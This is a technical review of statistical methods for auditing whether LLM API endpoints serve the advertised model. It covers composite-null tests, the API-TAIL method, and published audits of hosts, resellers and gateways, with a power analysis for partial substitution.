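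The Rank-based Uniformity Test flagged the uncorrected endpoint in only 18.8% of trials, presumably because the log-rank score averages over the whole answer and a missing space changes only the first token or two.

An auditor can find this kind of error by reading a few answers side by side, and should do so before reporting a mismatch. The effects of a repetition penalty or an 8-bit copy of the model are less obvious, so the test itself has to allow for them.

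### The composite null

A simple null hypothesis names one distribution, such as the claimed model at 16-bit precision and a temperature of 1. A composite null names a set C of acceptable configurations and assumes only that the endpoint uses one of them:

H₀: for some configuration c in C, the endpoint's answers follow the distribution P_c.

The auditor does not know which configuration an honest provider has chosen, so the limit on false alarms has to hold for every allowed configuration. A test with a 5% limit can flag an honest endpoint at most 5% of the time, whether the endpoint uses a temperature of 0.7, a repetition penalty or any other setting in C.

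In their audit of commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues used a small composite null hypothesis that included the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They collected a reference sample at each precision, tested the endpoint against each sample separately, and flagged it only if both p-values were below the significance level α.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α without further correction. If the provider honestly serves the 32-bit version, the test against the 32-bit reference gives a p-value below α with probability at most α. A false alarm requires the other test to reject as well, so it cannot be more likely than that. The same argument applies if the provider honestly serves the 16-bit version.

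Requiring a substitute to fail both tests before it is flagged lowers power, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If each test alone would flag a certain substitute 70% of the time, the combined rule flags it between 40% and 70% of the time, depending on how often both tests flag it together. The combined power can't exceed that of the weaker test, and adding more references can't increase it. Collecting fresh samples from every reference would also become expensive if there were many configurations.

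### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, extends the composite null to between 16 and 19 configurations. It relies on a difference between honest settings and partial substitution. A setting such as the temperature affects all of an endpoint's answers, whereas a provider that substitutes 10% of answers leaves the other 90% unchanged. The test therefore allows for shifts in the whole batch and looks for individual answers that still stand out. It needs only text from the endpoint, with one answer per prompt, but the auditor must have the claimed model's weights. The procedure has four steps:

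1. Score each answer by how much more surprising it is than the claimed model would expect.
2. Find the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3 at that temperature.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds the highest limit for any honest configuration.

**Scoring an answer.** The surprisal of a token is −log q, where q is the probability that the claimed model gives to the token after the preceding text. At each position t, the auditor computes the surprisal sₜ of the token in the answer, the average surprisal Hₜ that the model expects there (the entropy of its next-token distribution), and the variance σₜ² of the surprisal. The score of an answer is

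z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²).

Subtracting the entropy makes scores comparable across prompts. Almost any opening word of a poem has a fairly low probability, but the entropy at that point is also high, so the poem does not score highly just for being a poem.

Suppose that at every position of a 30-token answer the model gives one token a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. An answer sampled from the model contains three of the unlikely tokens on average, and an answer with exactly three scores 0. An answer with seven scores 2.4, and one with eight scores 3.04, which is just enough to count as atypical. About 0.8% of the claimed model's answers contain eight or more unlikely tokens, so a batch of 200 genuine answers would include one or two of them. Under a normal distribution, the expected number would be only about 0.3. This is one reason to set the final threshold by simulation rather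 than from a standard formula.

The probabilities in the score depend on the temperature, which the auditor may not know. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens less surprising and raises the entropy, so it lowers the scores. The auditor therefore estimates the temperature by trying every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and choosing the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. The chosen temperature also partly corrects for other settings, such as penalties or truncation, that make all of the answers more or less surprising.

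Substituted answers also affect the fit, but only slightly if there are few of them. For short Qwen answers requested at a temperature of 0.5, the fitted temperature averaged 0.498 with honest traffic and 0.567 when 10% of the answers came from a previous release of Qwen.

The fit gives every answer equal weight. The more usual method, maximum likelihood, gives more weight to answers whose surprisal varies more. When TokenRhythm tried maximum likelihood, the fitted temperatures were similar, but more honest answers from endpoints with penalties or system prompts scored high. The threshold had to rise to cover them, in one case from 5 to 10 answers out of 200, and power fell by 63 percentage points.

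To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model locally under every configuration in a pool, using prompts that do not appear in the audit. The pool covers different temperatures and truncation settings, five combinations of penalties, a default system prompt, and weights stored at 8 or 4 bits. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count of atypical answers that at most 5% of those audits exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold for every endpoint.

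A count above the highest limit is also above all the others, so this follows the same logic as Gao and colleagues' rule. However, it reduces the test's power. If one configuration has a limit of 3 and another has a limit of 7, the threshold is 7, so a provider that uses the first configuration can add several substituted answers before the count exceeds the threshold.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Scoring the answers took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip, depending on their length.

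### False alarms on real endpoints

TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B. It used short answers of at most 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and longer answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate of any endpoint in each group, with 200 requests per audit.

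| Model and answer length | Honest configurations | Threshold | Highest false-alarm rate | Same, without penalties in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 18 | 7 | 3.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 19 | 5 | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 16 | 8 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 18 | 5 | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The highest rate, 6.9%, is above the 5% used in the calibration but below the 10% that the company had set as its limit for real endpoints. The theoretical guarantee covers only configurations in the pool, and a real endpoint may use one outside it.

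The 26.9% in the last column is for the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer, which applies the presence penalty. An auditor who had not thought to include penalties in the pool would have flagged the most authoritative source of the model in more than a quarter of audits. TokenRhythm fixed the pool before scoring any of the answers it had collected, but this penalty was already known from an earlier study. Another undocumented setting could cause the same false alarms until someone discovers it and adds it to the pool.

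The label "honest" also rests partly on trust. A provider counted as honest if it advertised 8-bit or 16-bit weights (or stated no precision), documented no system prompt of its own, and responded to the temperature setting. Eight of the 26 endpoints stated no precision. If one of those eight secretly served a 4-bit copy, each audit it passed was counted as correct.

### Why the older tests lost their power

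TokenRhythm also calibrated adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the Rank-based Uniformity Test on the same pool. With this calibration, both tests had zero power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. On the same short answers, *API-TAIL* had a power of 0.33 against the main substitute for Qwen and 0.89 against the one for Gemma.

The likely reason is that both older tests are very sensitive to temperature. Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found temperature differences easy to detect. With a composite null, the threshold therefore has to be high enough to accept 200 answers at the wrong temperature. Replacing 20 of them with another model's answers changes the overall statistic much less, so the substitution is harder to detect. TokenRhythm's method had the same problem without its fitted temperature, and its power fell to zero in three of the four groups in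 the table.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the adapted version of Model Equality Testing, which had only two answers per prompt from each source, compared with about ten in the original design. But in a separate check on Qwen, with ten answers per prompt and a pool of 11 configurations, it still had zero power against two substitutes when up to 25% of answers were substituted. The company did not report a version of either older test with a fitted temperature, so the comparison does not show whether that change alone would make them effective. It also provides little evidence about a provider that substitutes every answer, the case for which Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing.

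The company has a commercial interest in the subject. Another of its reports, *Agentic Routing* (2026), describes its product OpenSquilla, which chooses a model for each step of an AI agent's work, partly to reduce costs. OpenSquilla depends on providers serving the models they advertise. *API-TAIL* lists no outside group among its contributors, so the favourable comparison with the older tests comes from the new test's developers.

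### Which deviations should count as honest?

Which configurations belong in the pool depends on what the auditor thinks the customer has paid for, which statistics cannot settle. Researchers disagree even about temperature. Zhu and colleagues want a test to flag an endpoint that uses the wrong temperature, because a customer who sets the temperature expects the provider to respect it. *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore such differences because they do not show that anyone has replaced the model. An auditor who cares about both could report the fitted temperature separately, since the method already estimates it.

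Undisclosed 4-bit weights are harder to classify. A provider can argue that they are the same model, rounded more coarsely, and that quantization is a common way to keep prices down. But the customer gets an altered model at the full model's price. Gao and colleagues accepted only 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so their test treats a 4-bit copy as a deviation. TokenRhythm's pool includes 4-bit weights, so its test is calibrated to let them pass.

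Disclosure would be a reasonable way to tell honest variation from substitution. Eight of the endpoints in TokenRhythm's study openly served 4-bit weights, and an auditor could accept this from them but not from a provider that advertises 16 bits. The pool would then have to match each provider's description. However, removing 4-bit weights from the pool increases power only if they set the threshold. *API-TAIL* flagged the eight 4-bit endpoints in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers, so passing is almost no evidence of the precision a provider serves.

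Injected system prompts can trigger alarms even when the provider serves the right weights. One Qwen endpoint with a documented system prompt of its own failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the pool contained a default system prompt. A Gemma endpoint that adds a prompt, serves 4-bit weights and ignores the temperature setting failed only 0.4% of audits with short answers, but 53% with long ones. The effect apparently depends on what the prompt tells the model to do.

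A provider may add instructions for good reasons, such as making answers safer. But Zhu and colleagues also tested hidden prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training, which few customers would accept. Both kinds of prompt work the same way, and no pool can cover every possible wording. If the provider publishes its prompt, the auditor can add that exact text to the reference. If the provider says only that a prompt exists, the auditor can't distinguish the prompt's effect from that of different weights using the answers alone.

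## What have audits of real services found?

Auditors have tested commercial endpoints since 2024, and every audit of more than a handful has flagged some of them, with shares ranging from 15% to 46%. These shares can't be averaged into a market-wide rate of substitution, because the auditors chose different kinds of services, compared them with different references and counted different things. The reason for the flag is known for only a few endpoints, and no audit has proved that a provider meant to deceive its customers.

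### Companies that host open-weight models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving the 8-billion- or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. They compared the endpoints' outputs with those of Meta's published weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They sent every endpoint 25 Wikipedia prompts about ten times each, with at most 50 tokens per answer. They also sent the endpoints for the two 8-billion-parameter models 20 programming tasks and 20 general instructions, with up to 250 tokens per answer. The researchers ran each test on ten separate samples with a 1% limit on false alarms, and an endpoint failed if at least half of the ten runs rejected it.

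Eleven endpoints failed at least one test:

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the 11 failed the test with 50-token answers. The other three failed only on the longer answers, though length may not be the reason, since Gao and colleagues suspect that programming and instruction prompts are more sensitive to changes such as quantization. Each test cost less than a dollar, and the Wikipedia test cost at most $0.14.

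Some of the differences were as large as those between different models. The maximum mean discrepancy between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the full-precision weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Perplexity had not necessarily replaced the model. Its answers varied less than the reference's. For example, three continuations of one text about a book of interviews all gave the same publisher and year. A lower temperature or sampling from fewer tokens could cause this even with the right weights.

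Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the output. Fireworks AI mentioned its cache of earlier answers, and Together AI mentioned quantization. But Together AI passed every test, while Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock, which disclosed no such changes, had most of the failures. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI. He did the work at Stanford, and the company did not see the results before publication.

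Zhu and colleagues made a smaller comparison in 2025, using a local copy of each model as the reference. They flagged an endpoint as different if a test rejected it in more than half of 500 trials. Llama 3.2 3B was flagged at both hosts they tried. The Rank-based Uniformity Test rejected it in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, and Model Equality Testing gave almost the same rates. Mistral 7B was flagged only at Hugging Face, because of the missing space.

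Gemma 2 9B at Nebius counted as unchanged, but the two tests rejected it in 31% and 43% of trials. They rejected the same model on a different chip in only 6% and 8%. The Nebius copy therefore probably differed from the reference, but by too little to reach the cutoff. Apart from the missing space, Zhu and colleagues did not look for the causes of these differences.

A sensitive enough test can distinguish almost any two hosts. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked several providers of one open-weight model for random numbers and strings. They could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to quantization and the low-level routines that run the model.

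### A fault at the developer

In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks. Their cause is public, which is rare, because the company published a postmortem. Chauvin and colleagues cite the case as an example of routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers.

To an outside tester, a bug that degrades only some answers looks like partial substitution. At their worst, the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, so about eight of 50 test requests would have returned a degraded answer.

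The case also shows a weakness of using the official API as a reference. A reseller that honestly forwarded every request to Anthropic would have passed on the same faulty answers, so comparing the two would not have revealed the fault. If the auditor had collected the reference during the fault and tested the reseller after the repair, the reseller might have looked dishonest.

### Unofficial resellers

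Some resellers offer proprietary models at a discount, or in countries where the developers do not sell them. Zhang and colleagues, in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured how widely researchers use such services. They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. After searching GitHub for the same endpoints, they had found 17 resellers in the code of 187 papers. They could not verify who operated 15 of the 17.

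They tested only three of the 17 resellers, choosing these for their popularity and range of models. Between September and December 2025, they compared 24 endpoints (eight models at each reseller) with the official APIs. Their main tool was LLMmap, which picks the closest match from a library of known models. For 11 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the claimed model. For three more, the match was right but much less close than for the official API.

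The 11 mismatches were of several kinds:

| Closest match | Endpoints | Claimed model and match |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated open-weight model | 4 | GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B (two resellers); GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B; DeepSeek-Chat and Gemma 2 9B |
| Larger or newer model from the same family | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash (two resellers); GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o; GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 |
| Non-reasoning mode or older release | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat (two resellers); DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek V3-0324 |

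Random error is unlikely to explain most of these results. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged those serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Model Equality Testing also found differences in 11 of the 24 endpoints on competition mathematics and in 16 on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions.

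The names of the matched models are less reliable than the finding that the endpoints differed from the official models. A reseller has no financial reason to answer GPT-5-mini requests with GPT-5, which costs more. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, far better than one would expect from a model with nine billion parameters. Their matches were also poor, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 and its own library entry. The resellers may have mixed several models, or served one that was not in the library.

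The evidence is stronger for the GPT-4o-mini endpoint that matched Qwen2.5-7B. Model Equality Testing detected a difference between its outputs and the official model's on both mathematics and science questions, and its mathematics score was much lower. When Zhang and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 43% in science and 3% in mathematics, compared with 45% and 14% for the official GPT-4o-mini. A customer who checked only the science score would not have noticed a difference. The reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI for this endpoint.

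An endpoint could also match the claimed model and still give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% on the official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three resellers' answers agreed with the official ones at almost identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The resellers might share a supplier or a setting, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

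Even a convincing match does not establish who made the substitution, because a reseller may buy access from another reseller and unknowingly pass on a false model name.

### Endpoints that change over time

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor endpoints for changes. They searched 93 inexpensive endpoints, found border inputs on 53, and queried those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They compared each endpoint's output with its own output at the start, and counted a change if the average distance between the two stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This rule excludes short faults and any change in the first or last four days of the trial.

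Eight endpoints (15%) changed. One of the changes that the test detected matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, so it was not secret. On January 29, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with about twice as many parameters.

Two more changes affected DeepSeek V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced on January 23 that it was redirecting requests for the same model to DeepSeek V3.1, and Chauvin and colleagues think these two hosts may have made a similar switch. The other five changes have no known explanation. New weights, new chips or a software update could have caused them.

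Hourly checks of this kind would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year at these endpoints' prices.

### Gateways

Gateways sell access to many developers' models through a single account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, whose names they partly masked. They asked 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and required the model to list its reasoning steps before the final answer. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on answers from the official APIs, using features such as the number of steps, the length of the answer and whether it was correct.

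Each gateway answered every question five times per model, which gave 275 answers. The table shows the share of answers that the classifier attributed to the claimed model.

| Claimed model | Gateways offering it | Official API | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 98% | 47% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 97% | 13% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 96% | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 97% | 58% | 97% |

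These figures do not directly measure substitution rates. At one gateway, the classifier recognised 48% of the answers labelled GPT-5. This would mean that the gateway sent about half of its GPT-5 requests to other models only if the classifier never mistook another model for GPT-5 and the gateway's settings did not affect recognition. A hidden system prompt could change the length or structure of every answer, and Lin and colleagues did not test how the classifiers respond to one. They also set no cutoff above which a gateway passes, so their results have no false-alarm rate.

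Fang and colleagues ran an adapted version of the method on 12 official endpoints and got no false alarms, so the classifiers are unlikely to be simply failing on fresh answers from the right model. A share as low as 13% therefore needs another explanation, though not necessarily a cheaper model.

Lin and colleagues also checked the gateways' GPT-4o charges against their published prices and reported token counts. Eight of the ten charged the expected amount. One overcharged by 7.6% and another by 63%, billing $11.09 for usage that should have cost $6.81. The classifier recognised about 90% of the second gateway's answers as GPT-4o, so that gateway apparently served mostly the right model but overcharged for it. The gateway with the lowest shares of answers recognised as GPT-4o and GPT-5 billed its GPT-4o requests correctly, so an accurate bill is not evidence that a gateway served the right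 model.

A further test checked whether the model remembered facts from earlier in a 25-turn conversation. In five runs, the official GPT-4o answered correctly every time. The model served by one gateway answered correctly in only one run at turn 24 and two runs at turn 25. The gateway may have used a weaker model or silently removed part of the conversation to save tokens. Tests with short prompts would miss this removal because they give the gateway nothing to remove.

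Lin and colleagues found no explicit disclosure of any of these practices in the gateways' public documentation. This makes the differences harder to excuse as advertised features, but it does not show whether they were deliberate or caused by a technical fault.

### Cheap and expensive versions of the same model

Fang and colleagues audited 28 reseller endpoints on six platforms in 2026. They asked each endpoint for obscure numerical facts on which the claimed model reliably gives the same answer, right or wrong, and counted how often the endpoint's answer differed. The reference answers came from endpoints at fixed providers on OpenRouter, such as Amazon Bedrock for Claude Opus 4.6. They flagged an endpoint if it disagreed with the reference significantly more often than the reference disagreed with itself, with a 5% limit on false alarms.

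Seven endpoints failed, six of them for Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on four of five platforms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two of six, and GLM-4.7 on one of four. None of the 13 endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash failed. The two Claude models were also the most expensive of the six models, so a reseller could save the most by replacing them.

The seven results differ in strength. On one platform, Opus gave a different answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the reference. When Fang and colleagues compared four models in the laboratory, other models disagreed with the reference answers 21% to 56% of the time, so 47.9% is what one would expect if another model answered every request. Two other Opus endpoints, at 8.2% and 9.0%, were close to the decision threshold and could be false alarms or cases of partial substitution.

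Seven platforms sold both Claude models at a lower and a higher price. The cheaper version of Opus failed on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. For Sonnet, the cheaper version failed on two and the more expensive version on one. The rate of disagreement averaged about 16% for the cheaper versions and 5% to 8% for the more expensive ones.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reseller's price relative to the official one did not predict how much accuracy its endpoints lost. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compared different models across three resellers, while Fang and colleagues compared two prices for the same model on the same platform. Paying more on one platform may get a more faithful copy of the model, but a high price at an unknown reseller does not guarantee one.

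The price pattern suggests a commercial motive, since an accidental fault would be less likely to follow the price list. But a platform might buy its cheap access from a supplier whose software adds a system prompt or changes the settings. Fang and colleagues treat their results as a reason to investigate further and say that finding the cause would take independent evidence.

### How resellers and developers have responded

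Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified have closed. The researchers had not told the resellers about the audit, because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved. They do not attribute the closures to their work. Any research project that depended on those endpoints can no longer repeat its experiments.

Several other resellers now advertise their honesty with "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. Zhang and colleagues describe these badges as claims that customers cannot verify. Independent testing sites, including Hvoy and CCTest, now offer automatic checks that an endpoint serves the claimed model.

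Zhang and colleagues also reported the suspected substitutions to the developers of the affected models (OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) and received partial acknowledgment. Developers try to restrict unofficial resale through their terms of service. Anthropic bars sales to unsupported regions, and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that resell access there. These rules can make resellers less transparent, because those that break them have a reason to hide where their access comes from. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers offer cheaper access for academics and a simple service for checking a model's identity.

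Zhang and colleagues are also notifying researchers whose papers use code that calls one of the resellers, and advising them to check the endpoint or repeat the affected experiments on the official API. Some recipients have acknowledged the notice. The team presents these messages as warnings about reproducibility and does not accuse the recipients of misconduct, since few researchers knew of the risk when they wrote their papers.

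## How fast does power fall as the substitute gets closer or is used less often?

A provider that wants to avoid detection can choose a substitute that behaves much like the claimed model, or use the substitute for only some requests. Both reduce the power of every test. Researchers have measured the effect of similarity mainly by experiment, but they can calculate much of the effect of partial use.

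### Other families and siblings

Gao and colleagues tested the widest range of substitutes in a single design, the version of their Wikipedia experiment that compares characters instead of tokens. The table shows the test's power for five claimed models when the provider uses the substitute for every answer and the false-alarm limit is 5%.

| Claimed model | Any model from another family | Hardest Llama sibling | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
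|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | – | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 83% | 38% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 75% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 53% | 100% | 99% |

The 53% is for a customer who pays for Llama 3.1 70B and receives Llama 3.1 8B, which is much cheaper to run. Power was 75% when the 8B model was claimed and the 70B model was served. The distance between the two models is the same in both cases, but the auditor sets the alarm threshold based on how much the claimed model's own answers vary, and the two models' answers vary by different amounts.

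A compressed copy of Llama 3.1 70B was easier to detect than a sibling with only a ninth of the parameters. Some of the 4-bit copies in these experiments were badly damaged, which may explain part of their high detection rates. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave some nonsensical answers to the HumanEval programming tasks and solved none of them, while the full-precision model solved 67%. A provider that converted the model more carefully would be harder to catch.

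### 4-bit and 8-bit copies

Comparing tokens instead of characters raises power, but power still varies widely between models. Across eight open models, the Hamming test's power against 4-bit copies ranged from 12% for Gemma 2 9B to 100%, and it was at least 89% for six of the eight. The test always detected 8-bit copies of the two 70-billion-parameter models, but its power was 36% or less for five of the six smaller models. For Gemma it was 6%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The test has little power against 16-bit copies, which are even closer to the original.

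Gao and colleagues' audit of commercial endpoints used a composite null and a 1% false-alarm limit, which lowered power further. Tests with Wikipedia prompts detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B only 9% of the time, while tests with programming tasks and general instructions, which had longer answers, detected it every time. For an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, power was 0% with Wikipedia prompts, 45% with programming tasks and 3% with general instructions.

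Zhu and colleagues reported areas under the power curve, where about 0.05 means that a test detects nothing.

| Claimed model and copy | Rank-based Uniformity Test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

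With 100 requests, neither test could reliably detect an 8-bit copy of any of the three models, even when the provider used it for every answer. Power also depends on the type of prompt. For the 4-bit copy of Gemma, the area for the Rank-based Uniformity Test was 0.39 with ordinary conversations, 0.30 with mathematics problems and 0.14 with programming tasks.

An area is easier to interpret as a substitution rate. If a test's power jumped from 5% to 100% at a single rate r, the area under its power curve would be 1 − 0.95r. An area of 0.64 therefore corresponds to a jump at 38% substitution, and an area of 0.39 to a jump at 64%. Real power curves rise gradually, but the conversion shows that these tests would mostly miss a provider that used a 4-bit copy for a tenth of its traffic.

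A change to the instructions can be easier to detect than a change to the weights. Zhu and colleagues added hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training and measured areas between 0.86 and 0.90. By the same conversion, an area of 0.89 corresponds to a jump in power at 12% substitution.

### Lightly fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning can change a model's output even on prompts unlike the training examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B at a low learning rate on 1,000 programming examples, then tested it with Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples, which took 42 training steps, the Hamming test detected the change more than half the time. Training on Wikipedia text made detection easier. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers, and could detect a change within the first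 pass.

The mildest fine-tuning in the TinyChange benchmark, a single training step on one example, is a much smaller change. Chauvin and colleagues could detect even this with log-probabilities. In 2026, they detected it from text alone by using border inputs, with a ROC AUC of 0.87.

### Why these figures do not form one scale

The ROC AUC of 0.87 for one training step is not directly comparable to the area of 0.39 for a 4-bit copy of Gemma. Guessing scores 0.5 on the first measure and about 0.05 on the second, and only the second includes partial substitution.

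A ROC AUC also does not determine the power at a given false-alarm rate. If the test statistic is normally distributed with equal spread for changed and unchanged models, a ROC AUC of 0.87 means 48% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, 23% at 1% and 7% at 0.1%. Without that assumption, the power at 5% could be anywhere from 0% to 92%. An auditor who runs hourly checks needs a false-alarm rate well below 1%, so the ROC AUC for a one-step change is little guide to how useful the test would be in continuous monitoring.

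The experiments differ in other ways as well:

| | Gao and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per test | 250 | 100 | 15 |
| Answer length | up to 50 tokens | up to 30 tokens | 1 token |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prompts | Wikipedia extracts | user conversations | chosen for their sensitivity |
| Reported measure | power at full substitution | area under the power curve | ROC AUC |

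The choice of prompts matters most when comparing the third design with the others, because only Chauvin and colleagues selected prompts to suit each model. One training step may therefore change a model far less than 4-bit quantization does and still produce a better detection result.

### Mixing in the substitute

Suppose the provider answers each request with the substitute with probability ρ and with the claimed model otherwise. If P is the claimed model's distribution over answers to a prompt and R is the substitute's, the customer receives answers from the mixture

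Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR.

Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = ρ(R − P). Every difference in probability, and therefore the total variation distance, is ρ times as large as under full substitution. For example, if a certain word comes first in 30% of the substitute's responses and 20% of the claimed model's, it comes first in 21% of responses from a provider that substitutes 10% of the time.

The maximum mean discrepancy used by Gao and colleagues adds up squared differences, so it shrinks as ρ². At 20% substitution, it is only 4% of its value at full substitution. Cai and colleagues measured the resulting loss of power by running the Hamming test on mixtures of answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit copy. The test easily detects the copy when it answers every request, but when the copy supplied 20% of the answers, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm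 rate. An auditor would need about 25 times as many answers to each prompt to make up for a signal 25 times weaker.

Other tests face a similar limit. The chi-squared divergence of R from P is

χ²(R‖P) = Σ (R(y) − P(y))²/P(y),

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Replacing R with the mixture Q multiplies each difference by ρ, so

χ²(Q‖P) = ρ² χ²(R‖P).

The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q/P) over answers drawn from Q. The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, and the average of Q/P over the same answers is 1 + χ²(Q‖P). Therefore

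D(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) ≤ ρ² χ²(R‖P).

Divergences add over independent queries, so the total divergence from n queries is at most nρ²χ²(R‖P) nats, where ρ is the substitution rate. False-alarm and missed-substitution rates of 5% each require a total of at least 1.61 nats, so n must be at least 1.61/(ρ²χ²(R‖P)). If ρ falls by a factor of 10, this minimum rises by a factor of 100.

For example, the substitute that differs from the claimed model by 0.03 nats per 30-token answer takes at least 54 queries to detect when it answers every query. When two distributions are this close and no answer is much more likely under one than the other, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so χ² is about 0.06. If the provider uses the substitute for only 10% of queries, the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats and the minimum rises to about 5,400 queries. At 1%, the minimum is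 about 540,000.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang and colleagues give a matching formula for the number of queries a good test needs in this situation. With error rates of 5%, the test needs about 10.8/(ρ²χ²) queries, or 18,000 if the same substitute answers 10% of queries. Even this figure assumes that the auditor knows what the substitute is.

### Rare, very atypical answers

The bound is useful only if χ²(R‖P) is small. The formula divides by P(y), so χ² can be very large if the substitute often gives an answer that the claimed model almost never gives. The bound then doesn't rule out a test with few queries, because a single such answer is strong evidence of substitution.

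Zhang and colleagues call an answer that is very atypical of the claimed model a tell. Suppose the substitute produces a tell with probability q. Each request then has at least a probability ρq of returning one, and the chance of seeing none in n requests is at most (1 − ρq)ⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to send

n = ln(1/δ)/(ρq)

requests, rounded up. If half of the substitute's answers are tells and the provider substitutes 10% of answers, 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1% substitution, the number is 600. The cost now grows as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ².

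However, the claimed model must almost never produce a tell itself. If the auditor raises the alarm after a single tell in 60 requests and wants at most 5% false alarms, the claimed model can produce a tell at most about once every 1,200 answers. Models that share much of their training rarely differ that much.

If the claimed model produces tells more often, the auditor has to count them and look for an excess. Suppose 1% of its answers are tells, compared with 50% of the substitute's. At 10% substitution, the share of tells rises from 1% to 5.9%, and the auditor needs about 115 requests for 90% power with a 5% false-alarm limit. At 1% substitution, the share rises only to about 1.5%, and the auditor needs about 4,200 requests. Cutting the substitution rate by a factor of 10 thus multiplies the number of requests by about 37. The multiplier is 10 in the favourable case and 100 in the unfavourable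 one.

### Measured power at low substitution rates

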